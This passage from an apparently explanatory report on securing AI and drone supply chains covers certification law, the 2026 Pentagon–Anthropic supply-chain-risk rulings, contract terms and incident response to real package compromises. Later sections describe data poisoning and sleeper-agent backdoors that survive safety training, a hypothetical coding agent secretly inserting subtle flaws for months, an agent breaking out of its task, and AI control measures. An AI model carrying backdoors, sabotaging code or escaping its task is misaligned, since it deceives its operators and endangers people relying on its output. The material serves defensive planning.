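The main weakness of banning products by nationality is that nationality is hard to establish and may not matter. Hezbollah bought pagers with a Taiwanese brand name through a company in Hungary. A drone assembled in Ohio may contain a foreign radio, and a spy can work in an American factory. Wyatt adds that even a country that makes all its own components may have to import the raw materials. A ban helps most when a government might pressure its own manufacturers, and does little against an outsider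 who breaks into a supplier in a friendly country.

### Certifying individual products

In certification, an independent laboratory examines the product itself, whoever made it. The laboratory can look for weak passwords, unsigned updates and unexplained connections, and thousands of buyers can rely on the same examination. The results would give the port much better evidence than a label showing the country of assembly.

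The EU has chosen this approach for most digital products. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties start, they will also have to design products securely and repair flaws for as long as they support the product, normally at least five years. Manufacturers can assess many products themselves, so a product can carry the EU's CE mark without an independent assessment.

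The Cyber Resilience Act excludes defence products, as well as certified aircraft and road vehicles that have their own approval rules. New cars in the EU must meet UN Regulation 155, which requires carmakers to show the authorities how they manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoning, which is the manipulation of training data or ready-trained components. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as managing road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The article will not apply directly to the machines most likely to attract saboteurs. The Act leaves cars and drones to the EU's vehicle and aviation laws, and it does not cover military systems at all.

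The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. Senior officials must also approve many types before development and again before use. The directive lists infiltration of the industrial supply chain among the possible causes of failure. The 2026 defence authorisation law directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering data poisoning, tampering and insider threats.

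Certification takes time and money. Wyatt cites an estimate that complying with the EU's data protection law would cost large businesses an average of 1.3 million euros, but gives no price for certifying an autonomous system. Wyatt also warns that AI bought slowly can be out of date by the time it arrives, while buying faster leaves more room for corruption.

A certificate covers only the sample and software version that the laboratory examined. If the maker issues monthly updates, the port will soon be running uncertified software unless the laboratory checks the updates too. The certificate also doesn't show that the delivered drones match the sample. A genuine Gold Apollo pager would presumably have passed testing, even though the pagers delivered to Hezbollah under that brand contained explosives.

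### Buying from several suppliers

A buyer can also assume that some supplier will eventually fail, and limit the damage by splitting its order. Suppose each drone maker independently has a 2% chance a year of sending out a harmful update. If the port buys all 40 drones from one maker, it has a 2% chance of losing the whole fleet that year. If it buys 20 from each of two makers, it has about a 4% chance of losing at least half (1 − 0.98²), but only a 0.04% chance of losing everything (0.02²).

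Buying from a second maker makes sense for a port that must always have some drones in the air, but not for one that mainly fears spying. One compromised camera may be enough to film the cargo, so a second maker almost doubles the risk. Wyatt makes a similar point about weapons. A single supplier can raise prices or dictate terms, and the buyer has no alternative when deliveries stop. Using many suppliers creates more places where someone can steal designs or insert a flaw, but Wyatt counts it as an advantage that fewer of them understand the whole system when the work is divided.

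The 0.04% figure also holds only if the two makers fail independently. They may well use the same flight controller, camera or copy of OpenCV. If they share a controller, buying from both offers little protection against tampering with it. The port should compare the makers' parts lists before paying for two sets of spare parts, training and inspections.

Wyatt's analysis surveys possible risks but does not measure how often they occur, so it cannot show which strategy is best. A sensible order for the port is to exclude makers whose governments it has specific reason to fear, then require an independent examination of the rest. It should pay for a second maker only if losing the whole fleet would close the port.

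### The Pentagon, Anthropic and "supply-chain risk"

American law also lets the government exclude a single company as a "supply-chain risk". In 2026 a dispute over Anthropic's Claude models tested what that term means.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, threatened either to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to compel it to supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused,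 and on 3 March Hegseth made the designation under two laws.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
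| Ruling in 2026 | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

The first law dates from 2011. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks.

The Pentagon's case began with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later dropped the argument that Anthropic could access a model already in use, and relied on the risk that the company would poison a future version. It also noted that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.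 Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may decline the government's business but that its control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain.

Anthropic answered that it could not see, alter or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems. A new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. The company said its two restrictions were open contract terms, and that the government was punishing it for criticising official policy.

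Judge Rita Lin, in California, agreed with Anthropic on most points. She read the first law as covering covert acts, not public disagreement about a contract. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings people cannot read. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it himself. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

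Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The company's motive did not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

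The two rulings are compatible because the laws are worded differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's reading of the first law, or her finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. But the courts treated some of the same evidence differently. Lin gave little weight to the refusal of CDC requests, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the appeals court cited such refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved them.

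Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the government's version of Claude. The appeals court reasoned that a company able to train restrictions into a model could do the same to the next version. These views can both be true, because Lin was describing the model already delivered and the appeals court was describing its replacement.

Lin also observed that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases. The government could have answered that such tests usually miss backdoors. That limitation makes the fear of a poisoned new version more reasonable, but it applies equally to suppliers that accept every contract term.

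The FASCSA designation remains in force and excludes Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not from the rest of the government. Contractors should look for indirect uses of Claude as well as direct ones, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation of Supply-Chain Risk*. For instance, a defence contractor might buy a reporting tool that uses Claude but whose vendor doesn't disclose this prominently.

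Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered it. They gave more weight to the military's choices during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse,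 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

Under FASCSA, as the appeals court interprets it, a "supply-chain risk" may be a company that has openly said what its product will refuse to do. Other buyers should therefore not treat the label alone as evidence that anyone has tampered with the product.

### What to put in the contract

A buyer can settle many of these questions before paying. Each promise in the contract should come with evidence that the buyer, or an independent examiner acting for it, can check.

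| Term | Evidence that the supplier complies |
|---|---|
| The supplier names the maker of every chip, sensor, radio and piece of firmware, and asks before substituting one | A parts list and an AI bill of materials, compared with machines that the buyer opens |
| Delivered machines match the one the buyer tested | Firmware hashes, weight, X-ray images and power use of randomly chosen machines |
| The supplier has no remote access except through a channel the buyer controls | A recording of all network and radio traffic over several weeks, including an update |
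| The buyer decides when to install each update and can go back to the previous version | A trial in which the buyer delays an update, installs it on two machines and reverses it |
| The machine works without the supplier's servers | A month of normal work with the connection blocked |
| The supplier lists every task the system will refuse and gives 60 days' notice of changes | Trials of the buyer's own tasks, repeated after each update |
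| The supplier reports a suspected break-in within 24 hours, even without proof of harm | A rehearsal each year, and the same clause in its contracts with its own suppliers |
| Security updates continue for the machine's working life, even if the supplier closes | Source code and build instructions held by a third party that has used them to build the current version |

The port should choose which drones to open for inspection, because a supplier could prepare clean ones. If someone has altered half of the port's 40 drones and it opens four, it has about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered drone. If only two of the 40 are altered, the chance is 19%. Sampling therefore works fairly well against tampering with a whole production run, but poorly against an attacker who knows which drone will fly over the naval dock. The port can make that attack harder by assigning drones to jobs at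 random after delivery.

The port should treat the traffic recording with the same caution. It can reveal a camera that contacts an unknown server every hour, but not a radio that stays silent until it receives a signal. If messages are encrypted, the recording shows where data goes and how much is sent, but not what it contains. The port should require the supplier to explain every address on the list, and should block all others.

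The contract should cover refusals separately, because the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on terms for them. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has required an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. That clause settles which uses are permitted, but not whether the model can perform them reliably. Doubt about reliability was part of Anthropic's objection to using Claude in autonomous weapons. A buyer needs a written list of permitted uses and trials of the tasks it cares about.

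Many suppliers will reject these terms from a small customer. RUSI, a British defence think tank, observes that buyers often lack the bargaining power and the information about distant suppliers to verify trust, so they tend to assume it. Several ports could buy together and share the cost of one examination. A port buying alone should probably give up access to the source code before it gives up control of updates, because it would use that control every month and could do little with the code.

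The port can also hold back part of the price, perhaps 10%, until the first year's checks are complete, which gives an ordinary supplier a reason to answer questions. This would not deter a company that a foreign service set up to sell one shipment, as Israel reportedly did with the pagers. To guard against such a seller, the port can ask the brand's owner, using contact details it found itself, to confirm that the seller is authorised and the serial numbers are genuine. It should also ask which factory made the machines, and visit it or send an inspector before the first delivery.

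## Responding to suspected tampering

A contract can require a supplier to report a suspected break-in within 24 hours, but on the first day the supplier rarely knows whether the intruder changed anything. Suppose an engineer at the drone firm discovers on 10 November that a package installed on 20 October contained malware. The engineer's account can change the flight code and the training images. The firm has to start responding without knowing what the malware did in those three weeks.

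### The order of work

The usual order is to preserve evidence, isolate the machines and accounts involved, replace credentials, find the last trustworthy version, check everything made since, restore the systems and notify the people affected. Some of those people need to know on the first day, so one team member should start notifying them while the others work on the earlier steps.

The team collects evidence first because the later steps destroy it. Restarting a laptop erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of a running program. The team copies the memory and the disk, and saves the logs before old entries expire. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from the cyber-security agencies of five countries, recommends keeping logs for at least a year. If the drone firm kept its logs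 for only two weeks, it would already have lost those from the day of the infection.

The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2012 and has since replaced, suggests that responders work in pairs. One person does the technical work while the other records each step and its time, writing down only facts. The team should talk by telephone or through separate accounts, because the intruder may be reading the company's messages. The team should also examine suspicious projects only on an isolated machine. SANS Internet Storm Center describes malware that could infect a security engineer's computer when the engineer copied an infected project to investigate it, even without installing anything.

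Next the team disconnects the laptop and suspends the accounts of the engineer and any AI agents the engineer started. It also looks for signs of the intruder on machines that nobody has reported. NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), warns that a superficial search can let an incident continue elsewhere indefinitely.

Replacing credentials is easy to do badly. In late February 2026, attackers stole a powerful token from Trivy, Aqua Security's security scanner. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the company replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. The attackers used the credentials they still had to publish malicious versions of Trivy on 19 March. Aqua removed those within about three hours, but on 22 March the attackers got in again, published more malicious files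 and made some of Aqua's internal code public. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that Aqua did not cancel all the old credentials at the same time, so the attackers could have used one that still worked to steal the new ones. The malicious Trivy release led to the attack on LiteLLM, which led to the breach at Mercor.

The drone firm should therefore list every credential the laptop could reach and replace them all at the same time, from a clean machine. The Canadian advisory lists resetting passwords too early as a common mistake, because an intruder who has several credentials will notice the change and switch to another. But the firm should immediately block any token that can publish software or update drones, even if this alerts the intruder, because it is too dangerous to leave active while the team finishes its list.

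### Malware that punishes the response

The Mini Shai-Hulud malware, which attackers spread through TanStack, complicates this order. The malware leaves a program running that keeps using the stolen token. According to the internet company Akamai, the program deletes everything in the user's home folder if the owner cancels the token. A team that cancelled tokens first could lose the engineer's work and the evidence.

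Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes how the software company prepared for this. It scanned all its computers centrally instead of asking engineers to check their own. If the scan had found an infected computer, Infinum would have disconnected it, copied its disk and confirmed that revoking a token could no longer trigger a wipe before replacing any credentials.

Copying a 500-gigabyte disk at 200 megabytes a second takes about 42 minutes, during which a thief could use the token. The drone firm can reduce that risk by removing the account's right to change or publish anything while leaving the token valid. This should not set off the trap, though the team cannot be sure until someone examines the malware.

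Disconnecting a computer from the network can also cause damage. NIST's 2012 guide gives the example of malware that regularly contacts another machine and overwrites the disk when it gets no answer. If the team suspects this, it can cut the laptop's power, which saves the data on the disk but loses the contents of memory.

### Finding the last trustworthy version

The last trustworthy version is the newest one made before the intruder could have changed anything, and the intruder may have got in long before anybody noticed. At Aqua, the attackers had access for about three weeks before the malicious release. The drone firm signed version 3.2 of its vehicle counter on 14 October, six days before the malware arrived. It can go back to that version if the file still matches the logged hash and the firm finds no earlier sign of the intruder.

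After attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, its maintainers stopped publishing releases and checked 40 earlier release files, 20 from PyPI and 20 Docker images. For each file, they computed the hash, searched for known signs of the malware and compared the contents with the matching source code. All 40 files passed. The maintainers also checked that the attackers had not changed the source code. The team released a new version through a rebuilt pipeline on 30 March, six days after the attack.

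The drone firm then reviews everything the engineer's accounts have touched since 20 October. At three code changes a day over 15 working days, the team has 45 changes to review, which takes seven and a half hours at ten minutes each. It also has to check labels, pictures, packages on the private mirror, new accounts and new tokens. If the intruder reached the build pipeline, the team must treat every build since that date as suspect and rebuild from checked source on a clean service.

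The team checks each backup for signs of the intruder before restoring from it. It erases infected computers and reinstalls their software. NIST says it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every affected machine if the intruder is very skilled and some of their methods remain unknown. The firm should install the restored software on two drones and watch them for a few days before updating the others.

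### OpenAI's two incidents

OpenAI responded to two supply-chain attacks within six weeks. On 31 March 2026, one of its automated build procedures downloaded and ran a malicious version of axios, which attackers had published with a maintainer's stolen credentials. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that this procedure had access to the certificate the company uses to sign its Mac applications, including ChatGPT. Anyone who stole the certificate could make malware look like genuine OpenAI software.

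OpenAI concluded from the timing and order of the steps that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway, hired an outside forensics firm and checked that nobody had altered its published software. It traced the cause to two settings. The procedure referred to a tool by a label that could point to new code, rather than by a fixed version, and it had no waiting period before new packages could be used.

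OpenAI then began phasing in cooling-off periods and other protections. On 11 May, attackers published the malicious TanStack packages through the project's own build pipeline. The malware reached two OpenAI employees' devices that did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that those settings would have prevented the download.

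This time the malware stole some credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could read. OpenAI isolated the devices and accounts, ended open sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted new code releases. It found no evidence that the attackers had used the credentials, reached customer data or altered its software. These are OpenAI's own findings, although it again hired outside investigators.

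The affected repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's Mac, Windows, iPhone and Android applications. The company replaced all the certificates and announced on 13 May that it would fully revoke the old Mac certificate on 12 June. Revoking it immediately could have made Macs block new downloads and first launches of genuine applications. The delay gave users 30 days to update.

The delay was reasonable because Macs check more than the certificate. Apple scans applications and records its approval, which is called notarization. Macs block applications without this approval by default. OpenAI had arranged for Apple to stop approving new applications signed with the old certificate, so a fake one could run only if the user deliberately bypassed the block. OpenAI also promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

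A drone that accepts any update with a valid signature has no second check against a stolen signing key. If the drone firm suspects that someone has stolen its key, it should tell the army to stop installing updates until the drones have a new one. It cannot safely send the new key in an update signed with the old one, since a thief could send their own key the same way. The firm needs a second key, which it keeps offline and uses only to replace the first.

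Introducing new settings in stages is normal, because a faulty setting could stop every developer from working. The drone firm should start with the computers that can reach signing keys. It should preferably also keep those keys out of code repositories, since employees who need to read the code seldom need a copy of the keys.

### When a model may be affected

A firm can remove a malicious package's code by deleting the package. If a model has already learned from a poisoned picture, the firm has to replace the model or try to train out the behaviour it learned, because deleting the picture does not change the model.

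A hypothetical company trains a language model to plan drone missions, in a run that lasts 100 days and costs $100,000 a day. Poisoned documents enter the training data at the start of day 51, and the company discovers them just after the run ends. It has three choices. Their costs are also invented and exclude testing.

| Choice | Cost | Delay | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the finished model further on clean data | $0.5 million | 5 days | The backdoor may survive in a form that tests miss |
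| Go back to the copy saved on day 50 and repeat the second half | $5 million | 50 days | Some poison may have entered earlier, or someone may have altered the copy |
| Start again from the beginning | $10 million | 100 days | Some poison may remain in the cleaned data |

Further training costs little, but the backdoors in the sleeper-agent experiment survived the usual safety training. A company that knows the trigger can at least test whether the model still responds to it.

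Rollback, which means returning to an earlier copy, depends on the company's records. The company must know when each document entered training, not just when it arrived in storage. It also needs the hash of the day-50 copy, stored where the intruder could not change it, and the running averages that the training program uses to continue smoothly.

Suppose investigators think there is a 90% chance that the poison entered on day 51, an 8% chance that it entered between days 31 and 50, and a 2% chance that it entered earlier. Going back to day 50 leaves a 10% chance that the model has already learned from poisoned data. Going back to day 30 would reduce that chance to 2%, but would cost another $2 million and take another 20 days. That is probably worth doing for a model that plans military missions, but not for one that writes sales emails.

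Rollback and full retraining both fail if the company does not clean the data well enough. If an attacker planted 3,000 documents and the company finds 90% of them, 300 remain, which is more than the 250 that were enough to create a simple backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. When the company cannot identify the poisoned documents, it should drop everything from the source that supplied them.

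Banerjee and Aarne note that later training may remove the effects of poisoning during pretraining. If it does not, they expect a frontier developer might have to restart the whole run, which they call "financially catastrophic". The developer will be tempted to settle for further training and a few good test results instead, so someone who is not responsible for the budget should decide whether to restart.

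The drone firm has an easier choice because its vision model is small. If a full training run takes a day and costs a few hundred dollars, the firm should repeat it. If the firm suspects the downloaded starting model, it should use a different one, since repeating the run would restore any backdoor in the original.

Meanwhile the drones can fly with version 3.2, as long as the suspect pictures were not in its training data. A company with no trustworthy version can stop using the model or restrict it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, a set of methods for using a model that may be hostile. A company can monitor everything the model does, give it only narrow tasks and run it where it can do little damage. Banerjee and Aarne consider AI control the least developed of the defences they discuss, so a person should also approve each mission plan.

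The drone firm must also check what the suspect model has produced. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that inserts subtle flaws for nine months before its maker notices. The maker's customers then have to rewrite their software because they can't tell which code is safe. The drone firm can limit such work by recording which version of which model wrote each piece of code or labelled each picture.

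### Expelling an intruder or watching

A state counter-intelligence service that discovers a spy may leave the spy in place to find out who gives the orders. A company can similarly watch an intruder on its network, which may show what the intruder wants and reveal other ways in that the company would otherwise leave open, as Aqua left them.

Suppose an intruder has four ways in, and the team has an 80% chance of having found each one by the end of the first day. The chance that it has found all four is only 41% (0.8^4). If watching for a week raises the chance for each to 95%, the chance for all four rises to 81% (0.95^4). But if the intruder has a 3% chance of doing serious harm on any given day, the risk of serious harm over the week is 19% (1 − 0.97^7). These numbers are invented, and a team would not know the real ones, but the example shows why a team needs a strong reason to wait that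 long.

| | Expel at once | Watch first |
|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | Stops further theft or tampering if the team has found every way in | May reveal the intruder's aims and other ways in |
| Main risk | The intruder returns by a way the team missed | The intruder steals more, alters the product or notices the surveillance |
| Legal position | The firm must still preserve evidence and meet reporting deadlines | The firm may be liable if the intruder attacks others from its systems |

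NIST advises a company to consult its lawyers before moving an intruder to a sandbox, an isolated system where the team can watch them. The 2012 guide also advises against watching an intruder in any other way, partly because the company could be liable. Reporting deadlines may also pass while the company watches. In the United States and many other countries, a company may not legally break into the attacker's computers to learn more.

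The Canadian advisory offers a middle course of reducing the affected accounts' privileges without obviously locking the intruder out. The drone firm could let the intruder keep reading harmless files while blocking access to the training data, the pipeline and the update server. It should decide beforehand how long to watch, such as 48 hours, and expel the intruder sooner if they try to reach anything that could affect a drone in flight. If they already have such access, the firm should expel them immediately.

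If an AI agent has broken out of its task, the firm can suspend it immediately and run copies of it in isolation to study what they do, although the copies may not repeat the behaviour.

A firm of 60 people rarely has the skill to watch a foreign intelligence service safely. It should expel the intruder unless the police or the national security service ask it to wait. If they do, it should get the request in writing and have a lawyer confirm that it may delay telling its customers.

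### A suspected employee

Logs show which account made a change, but not who or what was using it. If an engineer's account changed 250 labels at two in the morning, the cause could be the engineer, a colleague at an unlocked laptop, malware or an AI agent. The investigators should write down each explanation and look for evidence that would distinguish between them, such as the device used, its location and the building's badge records.

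The investigation needs an investigator who is neither the engineer's manager nor a friend, someone from human resources, and a lawyer. NIST tells companies to notify human resources when malicious insider activity has occurred. Bringing human resources in earlier is better, because they can stop an unfair process before it harms someone innocent. Nobody else should know the engineer's name unless they need it for the work.

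The investigators copy the evidence before they question the engineer, who could otherwise delete it. They record the hash of each copy and work only on a duplicate. Each time someone hands over the original, both people sign a form with the date and time. Under NIST's 2012 guide, the record should also include the place of storage and the name, title and telephone number of everyone who handled the evidence. A court may need this record, and it protects the engineer against a planted file.

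The firm can monitor its own systems within the limits of local law and its published policies. It should not open the engineer's private email, even if the password is saved on a work laptop, or search a personal phone without legal authority. If it has to suspend the engineer's access during the investigation, it should keep paying them and make clear that the suspension is not a finding of guilt.

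Two people should interview the engineer under suspicion, who may have a right to bring a representative. The interviewers should describe the specific events, ask who changed the labels and let the engineer explain, without accusing the engineer of spying. If the firm clears the engineer, it should restore their access and tell everyone who knew about the suspicion that the engineer was cleared.

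A firm should report some cases to the authorities before interviewing anyone, because questioning could warn a suspect or a foreign handler. These include evidence of work for a foreign state, theft of classified or export-controlled files, and deliberate tampering that could injure someone. If there is immediate danger, the firm should call the authorities at once and finish its own inquiry later. It can handle minor policy breaches, such as copying harmless files to a personal account, through its normal disciplinary process. A lawyer should decide whether to report cases in between. Police may seize equipment, ask the firm to keep silent and take months to finish, but they can obtain bank and telephone records that the firm cannot.

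### Whom to notify

The firm should list its contacts before anything happens and name the employee who will call each one. It should also keep a paper copy in case the network is down.

| Whom | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The army | Immediately if a drone may be affected, otherwise within the contract's deadline | It can stop flights and updates |
| The package registry or supplier | As soon as the firm identifies the malicious file | They can remove it and warn others |
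| DCSA and the FBI, for a cleared US contractor | As soon as it suspects foreign spying | They may know of related cases |
| Regulators and people whose data the intruder took | Within the legal deadline | They can act to limit the harm |
| All staff | Once a warning will not alert the intruder | They can look for the same approach |

US defence contracts normally give a contractor 72 hours to report an incident that affects protected military information, and require it to keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The first report can be short, but the contractor should state what it knows, what it does not know and when it will report again. "We have found no evidence that anyone changed the model" is useful to the army only if the contractor also explains what it checked.

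Sharing technical details with other developers helps them find the same attacker, but the official arrangements for AI companies are incomplete. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) published a voluntary procedure for sharing information about AI security incidents and weaknesses. The White House's AI Action Plan later called for a dedicated information-sharing centre, the AI-ISAC. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), government and industry were still discussing the centre in February 2026, and a CISA official did not know when it would be ready.

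Banerjee and Aarne object that the planned centre would serve critical industries that use AI, not the companies that develop it. They also point out that existing antitrust protections for sharing security information may not cover attacks such as data poisoning. Large AI developers have agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the government does not take part and the agreement lacks those legal protections.

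In July 2026, CISA set up a broader group for critical industries, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the group's charter leaves out the liability protections its predecessor offered. A company may therefore hesitate to discuss an incident there.

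The drone firm may be able to join the Pentagon's cyber-security programme for defence suppliers, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest as a model for AI developers. Even without joining, it can send its suppliers and CISA the malicious file's hash, the addresses the malware contacted and the name the sender used. Other companies can search for these in minutes, and they reveal almost nothing about how the drone works.
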